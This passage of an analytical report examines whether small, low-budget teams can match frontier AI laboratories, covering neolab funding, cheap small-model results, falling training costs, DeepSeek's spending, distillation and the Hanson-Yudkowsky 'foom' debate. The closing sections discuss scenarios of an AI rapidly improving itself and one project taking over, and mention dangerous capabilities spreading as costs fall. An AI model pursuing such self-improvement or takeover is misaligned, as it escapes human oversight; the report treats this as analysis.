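Lingfei Wu, the lead author of the original study, replied within weeks. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) object that the new measure gives an obscure reference as much weight as an important one. Their example is a Nobel Prize-winning 1995 experiment that produced an exotic state of matter in sodium, soon after another group had produced it in rubidium. The old index scores the sodium experiment at −0.55, as expected for work that extends earlier results, but the new measure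 scores it at +0.61, which counts as disruptive. The old index classes 107 of 511 Nobel papers as extensions, and the new measure classes 106 of those as disruptive.

Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams are still more likely to write papers in the most strongly developmental 5%. This supports only half of the original claim, since it doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers. The effect of team size on disruption may also be tiny, whichever its direction. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) corrects for the growth of citations over time and finds that disruption rises by 0.09 standard deviations from teams of two to teams of 25. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes the question as unsettled.

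This research fits AI poorly, so we can't infer from it that the next important idea in AI will come from a small team. Computer science was among the few consistent exceptions to the original pattern, probably because its researchers publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. The software data started with 16 million code bases, but only 26,900 had the links needed to calculate a score, and 69% of those scored the maximum.

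### What a list of authors shows

The Transformer paper had eight authors in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had 31 in 2020, Meta's Llama 3 paper had more than 500 in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 report had more than 3,000 in 2025. The Transformer team invented a design and tried it on one machine, while the later groups also gathered data, kept thousands of chips running, tested for dangerous behaviour and prepared a product for the public.

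Author counts also depend on who gets credit. One company may list everybody who helped for a few weeks, while another may publish under its own name alone. Author lists don't include the contractors who graded the model's answers or the engineers who designed the chips, and they don't show how many of the named people the project could have done without. DeepSeek listed about 200 authors for DeepSeek-V3, so a strong model doesn't need thousands, but 200 is still several times the size of a small team.

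### Few employees and billions of dollars

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest test of a small staff with plenty of money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 to build an AI that is safe and more capable than people, and to sell nothing until it has done so. SSI had about 20 staff in early 2025, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, and over 50 by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

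SSI has raised $8 billion, $5 billion of it from Nvidia, according to figures from *The Economist* that Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports. That is up to $160 million per employee. SSI expects Nvidia's money to multiply its compute tenfold within a year, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, describes. Daniel Levy, another founder, explained the plan this way: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." ("Cracked" is slang for extremely skilled.)

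Nobody outside SSI can yet say whether its approach works. SSI had given no public demonstration in two years when Nvidia invested in July 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Nvidia invested after a rare look at the research, which is some evidence of promise, but it also gains a customer from the deal. A rumour in August that SSI would soon release a language model remained unconfirmed.

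Investors call such companies neolabs, meaning new laboratories that put research before products. Several have a similar shape:

- Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with three former colleagues in August 2026. Inc. Russia reports that it has 43 staff, $1.2 billion in its first funding round and no commercial product.
- Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in autumn 2026, after $180 million in January, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. It appears to be the laboratory that Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, describes, which has no product and a valuation of $6 billion. Its aim is to train AI with less data and computing, and it still needed a billion dollars to look for a way.
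- Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion. It has released Tinker, a service for customising models.

*The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code. The investment firm Leonis Capital uses a wider definition and counts 119 neolabs with $94.3 billion since 2024, according to *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 新浪科技.

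Both counts average about $790 million per company. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, that would pay for two training runs like GPT-4.5's, with almost nothing left for research or salaries. Funding varies widely between companies, but the average suggests that most neolabs could not pay for frontier development for long without raising more.

Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology start-ups, which also spend years on research before they have anything to sell. A drug company's investors can reconsider after each phase of trials, but neolabs have no agreed equivalent, so their investors rely on the founders' reputations, who else has joined and how eager other investors are. A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that a small staff has made progress.

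James Evans co-wrote the 2019 study. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he drew on it to advise funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many small, disconnected efforts, most of which would fail. Neolab investors are doing that, putting hundreds of millions of dollars into each effort.

### What small teams have built with little money

#### A tiny model that solves puzzles

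In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model in a paper she wrote alone. The model has 7 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the 70 billion in the earlier cost example. Its best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

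The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. A two-layer network updates the notes six times and then the draft once. It runs this cycle three times, and can then repeat all three cycles from the improved draft, up to 16 times in all. Reusing the same two layers lets a very small network carry out a long calculation.

Training took about three days on four H100 GPUs, which costs roughly $580 at $2 per GPU-hour. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, the model solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 40% and 6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general model, had scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-2.

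She started from an earlier model by the company Sapient Intelligence and simplified it. Her model also trains on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, so it has to train again before it can attempt a new set. With separate training it can solve Sudoku and mazes. It cannot read a sentence or write a program, and its score does not measure how well the method would do on those tasks.

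#### A system built on other companies' models

Johan Land, working independently, scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 without training a frontier model of his own. His system sends each puzzle to models from large developers, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tries many approaches and combines the answers. It cost $38.90 per puzzle, or about $4,700 for a 120-puzzle test. OpenAI's strongest version of GPT-5.2 scored 54.2% by itself, at $15.72 per puzzle.

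Land therefore added almost 19 points to the best available model for a few thousand dollars, plus his own time. That cost excludes what OpenAI spent on GPT-5.2, without which his system would not exist. His lead was also short. Later the same month, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could also do many other things, scored 77.1% at about a dollar per puzzle.

#### A language model from a company of thirty

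Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, came much closer to building a general system. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight language model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Pretraining ran for 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips.

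Arcee put the cost at $20 million over six months, including salaries, data and three smaller models it built along the way. This figure is more useful than most because it covers nearly the whole project. It is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's middle estimate for the GPT-4.5 training run alone.

The first released version scored 87.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 85.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 63.3%, compared with 69.8% for Maverick and over 90% for the best closed models. Arcee had given this version only light post-training, so the comparison understates its potential. Thirty people had still matched a big company's model from the previous year on some tests, though their model was well below the frontier.

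DatologyAI, another start-up, prepared the team's data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial text, and Prime Intellect supplied the chips. The team also drew on published research from much larger laboratories for its design and training methods.

#### Training over the internet

Prime Intellect had earlier tested whether a team could do without a large data centre. Chips in a normal training run exchange results after every step, which ordinary internet connections are too slow for. For INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, the company adapted a method from Google DeepMind:

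1. Each site gets a full copy of the model and trains it on different text for about 100 steps.
2. The sites work out how far each parameter has moved and compress these changes to a quarter of their size.
3. They average the changes, update the shared model and start again.

Exchanging data a hundredth as often, and making each exchange a quarter of the size, cuts the traffic by a factor of 400. In late 2024, the model trained on a trillion tokens in 42 days, using chips that thirty contributors supplied on three continents. At most 112 H100s ran at once. Even running all 112 for the full 42 days would have cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

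INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU before post-training, where guessing gives 25%. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, scored 45.3% with about 40% more compute. INTELLECT-1 used Llama 3's design and text from public collections, and its post-training used a larger Meta model. In 2026 a similar project, Covenant-72B, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers reported results close to those of the largest Llama 2, which was by then nearly three years old.

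Spreading a training run over the internet removes the need for one big building and for a single owner of the chips. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, and both projects used expensive data-centre chips rather than the kind people have at home.

### AI agents as staff

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing files, running code and correcting its mistakes. If agents can do the work of engineers, a small team needs to hire fewer engineers.

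Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, ported it to another programming language in 11 days. He was the only engineer and used about 50 agent workflows, or series of tasks for agents. Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do and existing tests can catch many of the errors. Sumner was also not working on a small budget, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

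Companies are also assigning similar projects to very small teams and paying for as much computing as the work takes. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wants two people to rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, according to thezvi's *AI #193*. The project leader has four weeks and unlimited tokens to show that it can be done. *AI #190*, by the same writer, reports that a small team at Anthropic took five months to build a replacement for GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

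Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 agents at once, between five and six for each of its 5,300 employees. If computing cost $5 per agent-hour, one agent running all year would cost about $44,000, much less than an engineer. A hundred would cost $4.4 million, and 30,000 would cost $1.3 billion. The real price varies enormously with the model and the task, but a team that replaces salaries with agents still has to pay for computing.

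#### Engineering and research judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task than porting. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, received the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

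Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But the split between engineering and judgement fits developers' accounts of their work, in which people still choose what is worth trying. If so, a team of five could run as many experiments as a team of fifty, provided it could pay for them, but it would still need to choose them well.

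Discovery Loop aims to automate more of this work. Its agents propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and use the results to plan the next ones. Dean says the agents have completed over 5,000 of these cycles, and that by some measures his staff are at least ten times as productive as they were at their previous organisations. These are the company's own claims, and it has not shown that its agents can develop stronger models without people.

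#### Who gains more

Agents can supply more missing expertise to a small team than to a large one. A small team may have nobody who knows how to write fast code for a new chip or repair a failed training run, while a large laboratory has whole departments for both. In its first months, Discovery Loop built its own file system, version-control system and job scheduler, which would once have taken a staff of 43 much longer.

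However, large laboratories have a price advantage. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid on average nearly seven times what it cost the company to run Claude for them. Anthropic's researchers can use Claude at cost and get new versions before customers do. A small team could instead run an open-weight model on rented chips, but that model would usually be weaker.

Agents also make a small team's lack of money matter more than its lack of people. Suppose a start-up has 10 researchers and $10 million a year for computing, while its rival has 1,000 researchers and $10 billion. The start-up has a hundredth of the people and a thousandth of the money. If both can buy research labour by running agents, the start-up gets far more done than before, but its total research labour falls from a hundredth of its rival's towards a thousandth.

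The start-up would do better than this if small experiments were enough, or if the rival's extra agents mostly repeated one another's work. Agents also need chips that could otherwise run experiments. If large experiments are as hard to replace as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, extra agents soon add little for anybody. In that case, the teams with the most to gain are those with a few people of excellent judgement and a great deal of computing power, which is the kind of company SSI's investors are funding.

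## How cheaply others can catch up

A team without a neolab's budget can wait for a richer company to build something and then reproduce it. That usually costs less than building it first, and the cost keeps falling for years as researchers find better methods and prepare better data, and as newer chips perform each operation for less money. Followers can also learn from the leader's papers and its model's answers, and they can hire its engineers.

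### How fast the cost falls

Suppose that a capability takes $100 million of computing today, and that better methods cut the computing needed by the same factor every year. If the factor is 3, the cost after four years is

$100 million ÷ 3⁴ = $1.2 million

If it is 6, the cost is

$100 million ÷ 6⁴ = $77,000

Raising the first sum requires investors, while a university group could raise the second. If chips also keep delivering 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, as in Barnett's data, the two figures drop to about $430,000 and $27,000. All these figures cover one successful training run and exclude failed attempts, salaries and data.

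Published estimates of the annual factor range from about 3 to 60, mainly because they measure different things.

#### Training compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier, gives the lowest estimate. The researchers fitted a formula to how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from standard collections. The computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pretraining and predates reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers later called Whitfill's argument that the study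 overestimates progress potentially devastating.

A newer estimate of about 6 a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses tests of ability instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 tests into a single scale and then related each model's place on it to its training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

As methods and data improve, developers need less training compute to reach the same ability. If b is the quality of the methods and data, and k is how much extra compute helps, then a rise of Δb in a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). For frontier models, Δb was 0.297 and k averaged 0.168, so developers could reach the same ability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute.

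To measure k, the researchers needed models that were built the same way but differed in size. They had only twelve, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations give factors of 5 and 4, and the third gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50, so the data are compatible with almost no improvement. The main estimate also excludes models known to be distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the total would omit the computing that produced the stronger model.

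Followers can use distillation, though, so excluding it may understate how fast they catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Barnett work, includes distilled models. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and sets a series of score thresholds. For each threshold, it fits a trend line through the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The median trend is a 16-fold fall in training compute per year. An average that gives more weight to thresholds with more of these models is a 57-fold fall, which the title rounds to 60.

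The training compute needed to match an earlier model can fall quickly. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better and took about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But Alibaba trained it partly on the outputs of a larger model, and it writes so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to use than Qwen2.5-72B.

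The individual lines range from a twofold fall per year to a 30,000-fold one. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained with an enormous amount of computing. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less, although no one had made a tenfold improvement in methods that week. When a critic raised this in the comments on MIRI's post, the author removed Grok 3 and another very large model, and the average dropped to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic also suspected that developers had tuned newer models to the tests, and pointed out that reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use.

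Even so, the two made fairly similar forecasts. The critic predicted that the computing needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, and the author predicted 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, which makes the forecasts hard to check.

#### The price of using a model

A follower may not need to train anything if it can buy the capability cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score in science, mathematics or programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper calculated this price by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token available at the time.

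Part of that fall came from competition and better chips. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which many companies sell at close to cost, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this closely matches the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues and a guess by Amodei of about 4-fold a year. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the first figure is for using models, Ho and colleagues' estimate is for pretraining before 2024, and Amodei's figure is a guess.

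Running the newest frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year because companies made them larger and let them generate more text. The best available answer can therefore become more expensive even as older capabilities get cheaper.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Computing to pretrain a model to a given text-prediction score | About 3-fold |
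| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Computing to train a frontier model to a given ability, without distillation | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | The least computing that anyone has used to train a model to a given ability | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The price of running a model that reaches a given score | 5- to 10-fold |

MIRI's measure is the closest to what a follower wants to know, but its rates can't hold for long. At 16-fold a year, the $100 million capability would cost about $1,500 after four years, and at 60-fold it would cost less than $8. These rates are more believable for the first year or two, when followers can still remove a lot of the pioneer's waste. After weighing the estimates, Epoch AI's researcher guessed about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

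### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek is the best-known case of catching up. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, and a month later DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The apparent cost was so low that investors around the world sold technology shares.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and estimated the cost at $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 an hour. It didn't pay that rent because it had its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have needed about 57 days. Willison points out in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train on a similar amount of text. That is 11 times as many as V3 used, for a model that came out five months earlier and seems to have been weaker.

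R1 added a comparatively cheap second stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1 (2025)* describes how the company applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3. The model made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming and logic, and DeepSeek rewarded the attempts that scored above the average for that question. In a first version, R1-Zero, this alone raised accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make R1's answers more readable and improve its performance on general questions.

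In September 2025 DeepSeek said that training R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 an hour per chip, that would pay for about 12 days on all 512. But Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost roughly another $6 million, so R1's own training was about a twentieth of the combined cost.

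#### What the figures omit

DeepSeek warned that its cost figure for V3 covers only the final training run, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*. If its experiments cost as much, relative to the final run, as those of the three companies Denain and Wu studied, research computing for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

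Owning the chips costs far more than the published sum suggests. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, which includes servers and network, V3's cluster would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek could train on H800s because it and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had stockpiled them before the United States banned their export to China in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek paper offers new details*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in early 2025 that the two companies shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. This is an outside estimate, and High-Flyer may have used some of the hardware for trading.

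DeepSeek's staff cost less than their counterparts in California but still more than the V3 training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior DeepSeek researchers at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, against about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. At those junior rates, the roughly 200 people on V3's author list would earn $20 million to $40 million a year, which is four to seven times the published cost of the training run. Some were surely senior, and others may have worked on V3 for only part of the year.

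They also needed rare skills. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories worldwide had carried out many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks well. DeepSeek caught up for much less than OpenAI had spent, but it had experienced staff and a rich owner that had already bought the chips.

### Competing with a tenth of the computing

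Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Many Chinese and open-weight developers face a similar gap in their total computing budgets. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether such companies can make up for a tenfold gap by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods or distilling stronger models. A method that helps every company equally leaves the gap at tenfold, so each approach has to help the poorer company much more than the richer one.

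#### Inventing faster

A shortage of chips can make a company more inventive. DeepSeek devised new ways to save memory and simplify reinforcement learning. A developer with smaller training runs also loses less money when a risky idea fails. But rich laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for talent. They also gain more from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their study of LSTMs and Transformers.

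The essay also argues from history, noting that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is weak evidence that the inventions needed those companies' resources, as the essay concedes in a note. The Transformer's experiments ran on eight chips. But a single method that helps as much as a tenfold increase in computing is rare, whoever invents it, and the essay's best candidate, reasoning models, came from OpenAI.

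#### Copying methods

In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, about seven months after DeepMind unveiled it. The team knew the outline of the design but few details. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. They trained it for four weeks on 64 older Nvidia chips, using about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At the price used throughout this report, that much computation would now cost about $3,100.

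Reasoning models spread quickly too. Several companies had their own within months of o1, and according to word of mouth, Anthropic built one in about two weeks.

The author still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. A follower that learned every detail of a new model on its release day might need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. Economists find that companies benefit from one another's research, but the effect looks modest. In one study, when similar firms raised their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rose by 2% to 3%. The author admits that market value is a poor proxy for model quality.

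Leading companies can also copy those trying to catch up. They read DeepSeek's papers, and open-weight models are especially easy to study. Researchers move between poorer and richer laboratories in both directions.

#### Distillation

Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. In the original form of distillation, a small student model learns from the probabilities a larger teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. A company that buys access to a rival's model usually gets only the finished text, but it can still train on many good answers.

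Results can be dramatic when the task is narrow. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the teacher's compute. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

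| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA Diamond it scores only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger students' losses look small, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter student has only about a twentieth of its capacity to store knowledge.

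The distillation itself cost little. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $1,700 of computing. But Alibaba had already pretrained that student on about 18 trillion tokens, which costs nearly $8 million by the same calculation, and DeepSeek had paid for the teacher.

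For general ability, the author expects distillation to reduce the computing needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, do nearly as well on many tests but noticeably worse on questions that depend on remembering facts. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time.

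Followers can collect a lot of training material by distilling a leading model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it, which could amount to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used for its student models.

The leader can stop followers from distilling its models by blocking suspicious customers or keeping its best model to itself. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs the tasks, software and chips to do that. A company that relied on distillation alone would have trouble getting ahead, since once it caught up it would have no better model to learn from.

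### How far behind the followers are

The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the delay caused by a tenfold gap in training compute. Ten times the compute raises ability by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, so a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be about eight months behind. The lowest and highest values of k for the three Llama generations give a range of six to ten months. An eight-month delay may ruin a company whose customers always want the best model, but it may not matter to someone who only wants a particular capability.

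Measured lags are similar. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. In April 2026, it still found a roughly constant lag, even though the gap in training compute had grown. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, many of the best-value models on GPQA Diamond at low and middle prices were open-weight, while closed models made the fewest errors. Test scores probably make the followers look closer than they are, because a developer can train a model to do well on popular tests without improving it as much elsewhere.

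Models that people can run at home are further behind, but not by much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on four measures. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits, and the best gaming card of 2025 had 32 gigabytes of memory. The owner of such a card can run a model that a company spent millions to train, though they could not have trained it on that card.

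How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the choices of a few well-funded companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was preparing a closed one. Alibaba keeps its best models closed and releases others. When DeepSeek published R1's parameters, Baidu and other Chinese companies did the same with their own models. If these companies stopped releasing parameters, small teams would lose the models they now start from, and the measured lag would grow even if training a model cost the same.

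The lag could also grow if AI systems take over more of the research, since the leaders can run more of them. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more within a few years.

### Why the leaders also benefit

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two consequences of cheaper training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More people can afford to reach any given capability (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher capability on the same budget (the performance effect).

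Suppose a small team spends $1 million on a training run, a leading company spends $100 million, and efficiency improves sixfold a year for both. After about two years and seven months, efficiency has improved a hundredfold, so the small team can train what the leader trained at the start. If the leader still spends $100 million, it can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the ratio between them is still a hundred. If the leader's budget has instead grown 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of frontier runs did, the ratio is about 950.

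Better methods and data seem to have a large effect on performance. Ho and colleagues estimate that they would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed the same, which is more than half as fast as the frontier has been rising. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5.

Followers can catch up completely on a task with a natural limit, such as a test on which the leader already scores nearly 100%. In open-ended competition, where a better model is always worth having, a follower needs more computing power or an advantage that the leader can't copy. Dangerous capabilities are more like tasks with a natural limit. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the access effect will eventually put that skill within reach of many people, however far ahead the leader is by then. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest investors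 to discover such capabilities first, which would give everyone else some time to prepare defences before the cost falls.

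## Whether a different kind of AI could need far less computing

All the AI costs so far come from today's methods, so they are a poor guide to what a method nobody has invented yet would cost. If a new method could do on a few chips what language models do in a data centre, its inventors could also build the most capable system without matching their rivals' spending.

### The debate over local progress

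*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this possibility. "Foom" is their word for an AI quickly improving itself from weak to overwhelmingly strong. Yudkowsky thought a single project might achieve this within weeks.

Hanson began with an imaginary company whose staff build tools for building better tools, and keep the results to themselves until they can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed such a plan for computers in 1962. Six years later, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that the team would have survived even if it had been able to see modern software.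 He thinks most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson thought the disagreement was about architecture and content. Architecture means a system's most important and least modular features, and content means the many small parts that people can add or swap. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share it, the whole industry can grow quickly without one project getting far ahead. A project that wanted to get ahead through better architecture would need many deep insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold (2²⁰), and Hanson thought even that would be far from enough.

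Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them, because AIs with different designs can't easily use each other's knowledge. Two AIs that see the same apple form concepts of it in, effectively, different languages. In 2008 a programmer could download data for a new program to learn from, but could hardly ever download what another program had already learned. Hanson replied that pioneers usually start with incompatible designs and that an industry then settles on standards. He liked Cyc, a project to give computers a huge stock of common-sense facts, and said that expecting human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy".

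Later events support parts of both positions. Developers feed raw text into a mathematical architecture, and the results are far better than anything Cyc achieved. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that much of the progress came from one architecture, the Transformer. But the text contains a huge amount of human knowledge, which Hanson said an AI would have to inherit, and the Transformer's inventors published their design, so every laboratory could use it. Developers also use distillation and open-weight releases to pass on what their models have learned, which Yudkowsky had expected to be difficult.

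Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with two comparisons. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, largely because Chinese companies could cheaply adopt knowledge that already existed elsewhere. But early humans kept getting further ahead of chimpanzees, because useful genes did not pass from one species to the other. He then described two extremes, though the conditions that define them can also occur in other combinations. The last column of the table compares them with today's language models.

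| Condition | One project pulls far ahead | Progress stays spread out | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade code and knowledge | Mostly variants of the Transformer |
| Research results | Leading projects keep them secret | Developers sell or publish most of them | Closed laboratories keep many secret, open-weight developers publish more |
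| Leading projects | Few | Many | Few, with many followers |
| Catching up | A late jump in ability makes a lead of days decisive | Followers catch up cheaply | Followers often need months |

Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting a single winner because he thought an AI would gain a lot from improving itself. In his deliberately extreme example, someone finds a trick that leads to superintelligence five seconds later, and a rival is unlikely to find it in that time. But he conceded to Hanson that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and he now considered a world of many comparable AIs "not completely unthinkable".

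Neither man's argument shows how much the winning project would cost, because a project could pull far ahead through its own discoveries and still need an enormous data centre to use them.

### Byrnes's case for a cheap successor

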